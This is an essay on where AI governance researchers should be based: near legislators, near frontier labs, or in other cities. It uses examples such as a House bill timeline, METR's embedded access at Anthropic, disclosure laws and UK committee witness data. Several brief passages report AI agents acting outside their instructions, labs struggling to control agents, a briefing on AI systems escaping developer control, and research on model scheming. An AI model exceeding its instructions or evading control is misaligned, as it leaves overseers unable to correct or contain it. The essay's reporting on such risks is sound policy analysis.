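| 4 June | Release of the discussion draft | A proposal for what CAISI should test | 14 days until the separate bill |
| 18 June | Introduction of the bill | A correction to the muddled clause | 4 days until the replacement text |
| 22 June | Replacement text | A check on which companies and systems it covers | 3 days until the vote |
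| 23 June, 4:15 p.m. | Amendment on AI agents | A workable definition of an agent | Less than two days |
| 24 June, 8:11 p.m. and 9:10 p.m. | Amendments on interpretability and autonomous AI research | A sentence of wording, or advice on whether to support it | One night |
| 25 June | Committee vote | An estimate of the money and staff CAISI needs | No fixed deadline |

Researchers may have had less time than this, because the dates show when drafters finished each text, and the public may have seen it later. House rules require a committee to publish a bill 24 hours before a markup, but only some committees require members to file their amendments in advance. A researcher with no contacts in Congress could have sent comments on the discussion draft, but to help on Wednesday evening, they would almost certainly have had to know someone in the member's office.

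That favours people with contacts in Washington, but it does not show that they had to be there that night. Whitesides's change to the testing clause was 12 words long, short enough to agree on without a meeting at 9:10 p.m. The office did need to know that autonomous AI research was a risk worth testing for, but Apollo's governance team studies that subject from London and San Francisco. The published amendments carry only the members' names, so they do not show whether any researcher suggested the wording.

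The vote also gave researchers an unusually clear opening to estimate how much money CAISI needs. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI and let it hire no more than 15 technical experts under special pay rules. Obernolte proposed raising the budget to $100 million and removing the cap, then withdrew both amendments. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he acknowledged nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, and that he expected a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the full House. A researcher could make the estimate from anywhere by listing the tests CAISI has to run and comparing its staff with that of Britain's AISI, but one who knew Obernolte's staff would be more likely to get them to read it.

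Other parts of the June draft moved more slowly. Its ideas on independent audits of AI companies reappeared in a bill that Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed on 23 July, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A researcher who specialised in audits therefore had seven weeks to comment before the new bill, while one who specialised in government testing had two. Outsiders would have struggled to guess which part would move first, and early news from a congressional office would probably have been most useful for this.

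### Research that no official has asked for

The case for working near policymakers is strongest when a government will use the research and already has a question. It applies much less to research on labs' internal controls and is also weaker for long-range work. An official who plans only ten days ahead is unlikely to ask how countries should share control of a technology that does not exist yet, and a researcher who spends each week answering that official's requests will have little time to think about that question.

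Foundational research can eventually reach governments, but researchers may not need to live near policymakers while they do it. In its advertisements, GovAI takes credit for foundational work on subjects such as China's AI ambitions and AI capabilities with both civilian and military uses, yet it had no Washington office until 2025. Being near policymakers would have helped such a project most toward the end, when someone had to turn the findings into advice a particular official could use.

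How much this limit matters depends on when one expects the important decisions to be made. Someone who thinks governments will settle the main rules for advanced AI over several decades has good reason to study basic questions first. For people who expect the crucial decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours recommends choosing shorter degrees and considering fellowships or congressional jobs that get them close to policymakers sooner.

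## The case that governance research needs the labs too

In 2022 Ryan Kidd, who helped run MATS, a Bay Area programme that trains AI safety researchers, posted a list of projects he hoped somebody would start, including a programme that would do for AI governance what MATS did for technical research. He explained in the comments that he preferred a separate programme to adding governance to MATS, partly because the Bay Area "is not the governance hub of the US". Another commenter replied that "governance is not governments" and that the Bay Area is a governance hub too, because OpenAI, Google and Meta are all there. The decisions people make there, this commenter wrote, may matter more than those made in Washington.

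Dafoe's definition, which the commenter cited, covers decisions about AI no matter who makes them. Some people in policy take the same broad view. Before he joined the White House, Dean Ball became a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit, to study what he called private governance. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he defines it as standards, best practices and other mechanisms that people develop outside formal governments, with some government oversight.

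So AI governance research includes the study of companies' decisions, but that doesn't mean researchers have to live near the companies, just as economists don't have to work in a central bank to study one. Most of Kidd's other reasons were also unrelated to geography. He thought that political scientists and international relations scholars would need different marketing from mathematicians and physicists, and that people probably grow more as researchers in a group with one dominant academic focus.

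A researcher may need a lab's documents, its models or an hour with its staff. With permission, they can get all of these from another country. The case for moving near a lab therefore depends on a benefit that permission alone would not provide.

### Decisions that companies make alone

A lab's leaders decide when to release a model, which employees may use it before then, and what danger would make them stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause under certain conditions regardless of what its competitors did. No legislature voted on this, though it may well have mattered more than many bills. In November, nine months later, The Next Web reported that the organisers of a public statement against Anthropic had cited the decision.

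Unlike a US House committee, a company has no duty to publish a draft of a safety policy before adopting it, and it can change course quickly. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) described new cases every week or two since late August of AI agents acting outside their instructions. It linked to an October TechCrunch report that Anthropic could not reliably control its agents and was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. To comment on that measure before the decision, an outside researcher would have needed to know that Anthropic was considering it.

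As in Washington, hearing news early is probably the best reason to be nearby. Someone who sees lab staff socially may hear that a policy is under review. But employees often cannot discuss an unannounced change with friends, and leaders who want advice are likely to ask people they already trust. Dafoe has that position at Google DeepMind because he works there, and others would not gain it just by moving to San Francisco.

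Outsiders have also put pressure on a lab's decisions using little more than documents. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the scores to be very informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR examined internal material and Anthropic's written answers to more than two dozen questions.

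In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This is better evidence of influence than most governance researchers can offer, because a specific criticism preceded a specific revision. But the revision concerned how Anthropic justified its conclusion, and it is much less clear that METR changed anything Anthropic did with the model.

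None of this required METR to work inside Anthropic, but METR is based in Berkeley and says it shared a research centre with some lab employees. Its reviews therefore do not show that a group in Brussels would have received the same documents.

### Facts about models in internal use

Research on internal deployment (a company's use of AI systems for its own work) depends heavily on facts that only the company has. The public can test a released model, but nobody outside the lab can see how many agents are running on its servers, which of them can change the training code, or who reads the alerts when an agent behaves oddly.

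Researchers can study some questions about internal deployment without access to a lab. Apollo Research contributed a chapter to a Cambridge legal commentary on how far the EU AI Act covers internal deployment, and wrote an article for TIME with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on what such deployment means for national security. A lawyer can work out whether a statute applies to an unreleased model without knowing how any particular model has behaved, but checking whether a company's controls work requires that kind of information.

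METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows what a group can learn when labs cooperate. Four labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working notes a model generates before it answers). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved what it could disclose.

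METR assessed whole companies in that exercise and designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release something. This suits internal deployment, because a system that only employees use may never have a release date to trigger a test.

Researchers can get this kind of access from a distance. For a review of a pilot risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. A company can email the documents and answers and hold the interviews by video.

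A 2026 Anthropic pilot went further in making access independent of location. Outside researchers who study how people use AI usually have to choose between labs' own analyses, which focus on questions the labs choose, and public datasets, which contain too much casual use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that three research groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic collected the data for them with a privacy-protecting tool, and the groups did their own analysis. They could have worked from anywhere, but Anthropic still decided who took part and ran every query.

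Even with a better internet connection, researchers who rely on documents and queries can only ask about things they know or guess exist. An internal risk team might learn over lunch that engineers relaxed a permission last week, a change no outsider would have known to ask about.

### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that Amodei's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported the idea (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026).

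Anthropic started the following month, with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their reasoning about it. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

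EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment, workspace and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The six could have used company laptops elsewhere, so the offer of office space suggests that Anthropic expects some of the useful information to come from conversation.

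Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов reports that these categories include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies, including AISI.

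OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments mainly as tests of models, to confirm or add to the company's own safety claims.

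It is less clear whether OpenAI's assessors work in its offices, and "embedded" doesn't necessarily mean that they do. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, its staff read thousands of logs on laptops the company had supplied, which they could have done from home.

METR published the first result from inside Anthropic on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

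One finding that did become public concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version of the same report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

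I count this as a success for access, but it is weak evidence that researchers need to be near the labs. METR found the discrepancy by comparing a public document with a private one, and Anthropic could have sent the private one to a researcher in London. Perhaps the redacted evidence includes things METR learned only because its staff were in the building, but outsiders can't tell, which makes it hard to use the assessment to decide where governance researchers should work.

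The redactions also limit what other researchers gain. A policy analyst estimating how soon a rule on automated research will be necessary cannot rework the calculation, because only Anthropic and six visitors have access to most of the evidence. Like a congressional aide, the analyst can only read METR's conclusion and decide whether to trust METR. A second opinion would have been useful here, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

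Critics doubt that such an arrangement can restrain a company. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is weakest here, because a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave. Researchers who work at a lab by invitation have to consider what would happen if they published something that made the company regret inviting them.

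### Rules that depend on technical knowledge

The commenter in 2022 added that many governance projects also involve technical expertise. Reuel, Soder and colleagues made the fullest case for this in *Position* (2024). They compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time, and found that governments were relying on tools that did not exist. For example, the EU and the US both required developers to notify the government about very large models, but nobody had a way to verify whether a company was training one. Governments also required tests for risks that no existing test covered.

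The paper is now partly out of date. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two American documents it examined, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Governments have also hired more of the people the paper said they lacked. AISI had more technical staff than Anthropic in McAleese's 2025 count. Outside groups help too. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with AISI. In the United States, though, the House bill would still cap how many technical experts CAISI can hire under special pay rules.

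Testing has become harder, as Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 employees shows. A regulator that had written a particular test score into law would have found the test useless within a few years. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, pointed out in October that the software around a model, known as a harness, can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A rule based only on the model would then apply to the wrong system, much as the 2022 export controls failed to cover Nvidia's adjusted chip.

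Somebody who drafts such a rule needs to know this. But the remedy Reuel and colleagues proposed was to put more technical experts into governing institutions and have researchers work more closely with policymakers. That would bring engineers to the capitals, and it gives governance researchers no particular reason to go to the labs unless the engineers can't be persuaded to move.

Many of them can't, which is partly why AISI opened an office in San Francisco. But the researcher needs technical colleagues to ask, and they can be in London or Cambridge. Apollo, for example, keeps its governance researchers beside the people who run its experiments. Solaiman also said that evaluators need consistent methods and may need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reproduce a test. A company can share or withhold the weights wherever the evaluator lives.

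### What the law makes labs disclose

A legislature can compel a company to disclose secret facts, which gives people who favour working near policymakers a good answer to the argument that researchers need to be near labs to learn them. A researcher who helps write a disclosure law may obtain more information for everyone than one who spends the same year building relationships at a lab. The EU, California and New York have all passed such laws.

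| Law | Main disclosures by the largest developers | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has passed the training threshold, technical documentation, serious incidents | Mostly the European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU AI Act | A summary of training data | The public |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, reasons for any major change to it, a report on each new frontier model | The public |
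| California's SB 53 | Serious incidents, summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | The state |

The EU's threshold for these extra duties is 10^25 computing operations in training. The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act may have a gap where governance researchers most need information. When the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, some lawyers argued that the Act didn't apply to that kind of testing because of an exemption for research. Apollo's legal chapter on internal deployment addresses a closely related question.

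California's law, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has yet to produce any disclosures because the version agreed then takes effect on 1 January 2027.

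California's law requires a large AI developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This helps outsiders understand decisions such as Anthropic's on pausing, but only after they have been made. A researcher in Oxford can read the published version as soon as one in San Francisco can, though neither has a right to see the draft.

The most sensitive information does not reach the public. California exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from its public-records law, and it lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, much as Anthropic redacted METR's findings. Someone who wants to know what the summaries contain would do better to work for the state government or with its officials than to move near a lab. On these facts, disclosure laws make it more valuable to be near policymakers.

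Disclosure laws also only produce answers to questions that legislators thought of. METR's finding about the 1.97 figure came from a private report, which its staff had the time to examine and the skill to check by redoing the calculation. No law in the table clearly requires a company to publish its best estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. Labs sometimes disclose more than they have to. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the 186 pages of Anthropic's August documents contained a lot of new information the company was not obliged to disclose, some of it alarming. But Anthropic could include less next time, and thezvi acknowledged that he was judging only what it chose to include.

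A law could combine both approaches by giving evaluators a right to work inside the companies. That would address Gyges's objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, though not the objections about staff and independence. Current pledges don't go that far. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. If governments take this up, officials in the capitals will set the terms for the few people who do the evaluations in San Francisco.

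### Which work needs the labs most

The five kinds of governance work vary widely in how much they depend on labs. Nobody seems to have measured this dependence, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Kind of work | Need for labs | What it needs from them | What being nearby adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how labs govern themselves | High | Internal rules, permissions, incident records, interviews | A good deal for studying daily practice, little for legal analysis |
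| Technical governance | High for evaluation and audits, lower for compute and verification | Models, logs, sometimes weights | Easier hiring and quicker answers |
| Public-policy research | Moderate | Enough facts to write a workable rule | Occasional visits may be enough |
| Direct advice and briefing | Moderate, usually through colleagues | Recent, reliable findings | Little, if a colleague has access |
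| Advocacy | Low, except for campaigns aimed at labs | Public commitments and disclosures | Little |

Research on how labs govern themselves has the most to gain from being near them, because what it studies happens inside the company. A study of whether engineers follow a rule on permissions, for example, would benefit from weeks of observation at the lab, like an anthropologist's fieldwork. Comparing published safety frameworks doesn't require that access, because the documents are public.

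Technical governance is too broad for a single rating. Auditing a frontier model requires the lab's cooperation at almost every step, but researchers who study how countries could verify a limit on AI training need to understand chips and data centres, and might learn more from a chipmaker than from Anthropic.

Briefing policymakers depends indirectly on the labs. On 15 September the House Science Committee held a briefing on AI systems escaping their developers' control, with representatives of METR, Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI. METR was useful there partly because it had seen things inside companies that the committee had not. But the person who briefs the committee doesn't have to be the one who reads the logs.

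Even for the work at the top of the table, moving to San Francisco is a poor substitute for an agreement with a lab. Anthropic has given its fullest outside access to six people. A governance researcher who moves without an agreement will not see the logs, but can still meet lab employees, hear what worries them and find technical collaborators, which may well improve the research.

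## The case for working away from both

GovAI did its early work on compute governance in Oxford, which is neither a capital nor a lab city. Some people in the field want more researchers to work outside the usual cities. They argue that many capable people cannot move there, that people who live close together come to think alike, and that researchers who mix with lab staff find it harder to criticise the labs. Researchers in Washington and London may face similar pressures from wanting to please officials.

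### People who cannot move

*There should be more AI safety hubs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, names five cities where most AI safety talent works: San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. A recent graduate can usually move to one of them, but a lawyer in their forties with children at school often can't, however strongly they believe in the work. Many jobs in the field require relocation or heavily favour it, so employers end up choosing among people who are free to move.

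This probably hurts governance research more than technical research. A good programmer can start running experiments on AI models fairly quickly, but someone has to work at a regulator for years to learn how it treats a company that keeps missing deadlines. People with that experience, for instance in banking or nuclear safety, are usually mid-career.

*AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, a proposal by the founder of an AI safety hub in Lisbon, points out that many people cannot afford to move to the United States, Britain or the EU, or cannot stay there long term. By its count, there are seven AI safety communities in Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands.

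The 2026 post looks for new hubs where North American technology workers already live, and suggests Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. That list suits technical research better than governance, since living among software engineers would help someone who designs evaluations more than someone who studies liability law. Austin, Denver and Atlanta are at least state capitals, and California's SB 53 shows that a state can regulate frontier labs. But California has most of the labs, and Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, thinks a Texas law would be very unlikely to do much to shape how advanced AI turns out.

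### Shared assumptions

An AI safety researcher in the Bay Area is likely to have close friends, colleagues or partners at a frontier lab or in the same office. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field whose funders and researchers share a few buildings in a few cities, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient Giving, one of the funders the article describes, is Transformer's main funder.

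The article's best example comes from technical research. A group of researchers compared studies of scheming in AI models with studies of ape language from 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what they saw. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already think very powerful AI may arrive soon. The researchers who made the comparison take the risk seriously and want stricter evidence for it. Governance researchers depend on the scheming studies when they brief legislators, so a mistake that nobody in Berkeley or London noticed could end up in a bill.

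Shared expectations also affect which questions people study. If everyone in an office expects AI to overtake human experts within two years, nobody there is likely to start a five-year study of labour markets. They may be right, but it would still be useful for somebody elsewhere to have started the study.

According to the 2026 post, the AI safety movements in Britain and the Bay Area already have distinct identities and priorities, and the resulting debate improves the work of both. The post gives no example of that debate. Even if the difference is real, distance may not have caused it. London has AISI and a national government, San Francisco has most of the labs, and people tend to adopt the concerns of whoever employs them.

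A new city may not bring new ideas if its researchers read the same forums, take the same courses and apply to the same funders. The Lisbon founder's plan is to start hubs from a common playbook, with ready-made course material and regular calls from an outside mentor. The plan lists, among its main risks, that a hub's values will drift once it loses touch with the core of the movement. But new hubs would need some of that drift to counter groupthink.

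### The cost of criticising a lab

A young researcher in San Francisco who publicly accuses a lab of breaking a promise may be giving up a future job there. Labs offer high pay, prestige and a chance to work on the most capable models, and many people enter AI safety hoping to join one. The critic may also upset friends, or embarrass an employer that needs the lab's cooperation. People in the field call this the labs' "soft power". Labs don't have to threaten anyone, because researchers can guess the consequences and tone down their criticism.

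The argument supports leaving San Francisco but not moving to any particular place. At least one person who makes it found the labs easier to judge after spending more time with people in London and Washington, who had fewer ties to the labs. That person suspected that someone who moved the other way might have become more critical of the capitals.

Some of the harshest criticism of the labs nevertheless comes from groups based near them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release issued from San Francisco in November, announced that the group had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to gain power. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI in Berkeley, also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Many of the other signatories are professors at universities such as Harvard and Indiana, and are unlikely to be seeking jobs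 at Anthropic.

This shows that well-established critics can speak freely near the labs. It is weaker evidence about junior researchers, who have more to lose, and a list of signatories leaves out anyone who wanted to sign but decided against it. The social pressure against criticizing the labs may also be changing. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reported a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If the two circles separate, critics of Anthropic will risk offending fewer friends there.

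Moving away does not protect researchers from pressure that can be applied at any distance, such as legal threats. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, recalled an NBC News report that OpenAI had made a series of legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it.

A research group far from the labs can still depend on money from their founders and staff. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and staff donations could bring large sums to nonprofits linked to effective altruism. Even if the donors never ask for favourable treatment, a group whose research implies that Anthropic should stop building its models may receive fewer grants. A nonprofit in Montreal that relied on such donations would be less independent, in this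 respect, than METR in Berkeley, which takes no donations from the labs or their staff.

### Pressure from governments

Researchers in Washington are still exposed to industry influence. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) put spending on AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025. Officials and political parties also exert pressure, and the best-documented example is in London.

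The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is based at the British Library. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to its chairman asking it to put defence and national security first. According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, the institute had recently been doing more work on responsible AI and ethics, and Kyle made further government investment depend on the change in priorities. Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* quotes him acknowledging that the institute was independent, then citing its "current reliance on public funding".

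Staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, that the institute was at risk of collapse. The institute's leaders replied that defence would not be the only focus and that some health and environmental work would continue, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. The chief executive stepped down in September. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported that the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction.

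Kyle's letter cannot explain all 78, because the institute's chief scientist had already said in April, three months before Kyle wrote, that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue. Researchers and former staff had also criticised the institute for having little impact and failing to prepare the government for major technological developments (UnHerd, 2025), so having an office in London evidently had not guaranteed useful advice. Still, a minister did tell an independent research body what to study and tie its funding to its response, and he could have done the same to an institute in Leeds.

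A milder American case involves the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI and runs a consortium that has brought together more than 280 organisations to work on measuring and testing AI. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and added promoting American AI technology to its aims. Here too, every existing member had to accept the changes, wherever it was based, in this case by signing an amendment. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the new direction to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Members could still leave, and some of the earlier work survived, as NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

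Party politics can also affect how advocates speak. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025), some advocacy groups described safety in terms that suited the new administration, such as domestic chip production and an advantage over China. The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, went further, stepping back from policy advocacy to build risk-management tools for its corporate members.

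Advocates have always chosen words to suit their audience, and export controls may well make AI safer. Leicht describes a growing consensus in favour of "learning to speak Republican", but he expects officials to see through an old agenda with a new name. He argues that advocates who want a hearing would have to give up some of their recommendations. Politics would then change what they propose as well as how they describe it.

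A researcher in Denver who doesn't need a meeting with a senator next week has less reason to make that trade. But Leicht points out that an aide can learn in one search which side an expert took on SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of California's SB 53, so a partisan reputation follows researchers wherever they live. The evidence from both kinds of city suggests that distance protects researchers mostly from social pressure, and only a little from pressure by whoever pays their salaries.

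### What distance costs

The 2026 post concedes several objections to new hubs. The people who could set one up well have other valuable things to do. A hub needs a local community to fill its desks, but that community has trouble growing without a hub. Running one is expensive, although the post claims that money is not generally what holds AI safety back. The most serious objection is that concentration may be so useful that drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London does more harm than good, even after counting the contributions of people who could never have moved there.

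Part of that usefulness is that people can quickly judge whom to trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This puts talented people in places like Jakarta at a disadvantage, and it helps explain why ambitious people keep moving to Berkeley. MIRI reportedly once considered leaving Berkeley for Bellingham, a small city near the Canadian border, to save money, but gave up the idea because the community it already had was too important.

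Governance researchers also risk answering questions that no official has. Someone far from Washington could spend a year designing an audit system that depends on a new agency without hearing that the relevant committee had ruled out creating the agency. The risk is smaller for long-range research, where being hard to interrupt may even be an advantage.

### Three ways of working elsewhere

"Working elsewhere" can mean one person with a remote job, an organisation whose staff live in many places, or a new hub where people work together in person. Advocates rarely distinguish these arrangements, but their arguments support some much more strongly than others.

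| | One remote employee | Distributed organisation | Hub in a third city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people who cannot move | Yes, if the employer agrees | Yes, in many places at once | Yes, but only near the hub |
| Brings in different assumptions | Little | Some, if it hires widely | Potentially the most |
| Makes criticism less costly | Socially, though the employer is the same | Depends on its funders | Depends on its funders |
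| Main drawback | Isolation | Few chance meetings | Founders' time and money |

The argument about talent supports all three. An economist in Denver who works remotely for a Washington think tank doesn't have to move, and colleagues in Washington can pass on what officials are asking. But the economist has the same manager, funder and group chats as everyone else at the think tank, so the arrangement adds little diversity of thought.

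A distributed organisation can hire people who know several political systems and still keep someone in each capital that matters to it. Its staff may bring different assumptions to a meeting, though they share the same leaders and funders.

Only a hub gives researchers daily contact with people who live outside the main cities, which the argument about groupthink depends on. It can also house remote employees and whole teams from organisations based elsewhere. It is the hardest of the three to create. The Lisbon founder proposes sending experienced organisers to a city for three to six months to start a hub that a local person would own. Outsiders have helped to do this in Singapore and Lisbon. One sceptic replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and networks, and that existing programmes could give local founders the same advice without sending anyone.

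A new hub could also lose its people by succeeding. The proposal accepts that organisations may poach a hub's local leaders, or that those leaders may want to move to London or San Francisco. One of its targets is for at least five people from each city to get further fellowships or jobs in AI safety, most of which are still in the established hubs. A hub that met this target might bring new people into the field but leave it about as geographically concentrated as before.

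## Does being nearby produce access and influence?

People who advise governance researchers to move to a capital expect that living near officials will lead to more meetings with them, and that some of those meetings will change decisions. Political scientists have tested parts of this claim, but almost never on AI. Their evidence comes from British parliamentary hearings, interest groups in Brussels, and American legislators working on child welfare and COVID-19. AI may be different, because few officials know it well and companies keep many of the facts private. The studies are still better evidence than career advice, which mostly comes from people who already work in a capital.

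### Who speaks to committees in London

Select committees of the House of Commons examine what government departments do and question outsiders as part of their inquiries. Geddes (2018), in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, counted everyone who gave oral evidence to 24 of these committees between May 2013 and May 2014, a total of 3,225 witnesses at 1,238 hearings. Geddes also spent 14 weeks observing the committees' staff and members, and drew on 43 interviews with them.

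| Where witnesses came from | Without government and public sector | All witnesses | Academics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 47.1% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| South of England | 18.0% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| Scotland | 8.3% | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| North of England | 7.9% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| Midlands | 5.3% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Abroad and overseas territories | 4.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Wales | 2.4% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
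| Northern Ireland | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Not known | 5.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

The figures that exclude civil servants are a fairer test, because civil servants mostly work where ministers do. London has about an eighth of the UK's population but supplied nearly half of the outside witnesses in those figures.

The locations are approximate because Geddes had to look them up. Parliament's records usually give a witness's name and organisation but no address, so someone who works in Leeds for a charity with a London head office could count as a Londoner. The figures for academics are more reliable. London's lead among them is smaller, though London and the south together still supplied most of them. University College London sent 26 witnesses, Oxford 24, Glasgow 12 and Cambridge 10. Glasgow came ahead of Cambridge despite being much further from Parliament, possibly because several committees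 were studying the potential effects of Scottish independence that year. If so, relevant expertise mattered more than proximity.

Geddes thinks London does so well partly because committees rearrange their sessions at short notice when the news changes. People in London have the shortest journey, and they are more likely to be free and to be known already in policy circles. Committee staff also want a session to go smoothly, so they favour witnesses who are confident in front of MPs.

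But London would have a large share even if committees ignored distance. A committee investigating a bank has to call that bank, and almost all the major banks have their headquarters in London or the south of England, as do at least half of the hundred largest companies on the London stock exchange. As Geddes acknowledges, committees may simply reproduce an existing imbalance among the people they could invite. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to compare the number of suitable experts in each region with the number of invitations.

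This is a serious problem when applying the figures to AI governance, because GovAI, AISI and Google DeepMind are all in London. A committee that chose its witnesses on frontier AI purely for their knowledge would still hear mostly from Londoners, and a researcher who moved there from Edinburgh might receive no more invitations than before.

Few witnesses were researchers. Universities and other higher education bodies supplied 8.1% of all witnesses, and think tanks and research institutes 3.4%. Many MPs told Geddes that they had no time to read hundreds of written submissions, so witnesses had a real advantage over people who only wrote in. The witnesses' influence on policy is much harder to trace. A witness would have to persuade the committee, which would then have to persuade a minister. Geddes cites work by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, who followed seven committees from 1997 to 2010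 and found that the government accepted 40% of the committees' recommendations, and 14% of those that called for a large change.

### When witnesses could stay at home

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic meant that nobody had to travel to Parliament. If short journeys explain much of London's lead, that lead should have shrunk.

In the Study of Parliament Group's *Parliaments and the Pandemic* (2021), two Commons officials describe how committees moved to video almost overnight. Committees heard from witnesses in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Germany and Austria, often at short notice, and from patients who could not have come in person. Before that, a witness on a video link was hard to hear and at a disadvantage to the people in the room.

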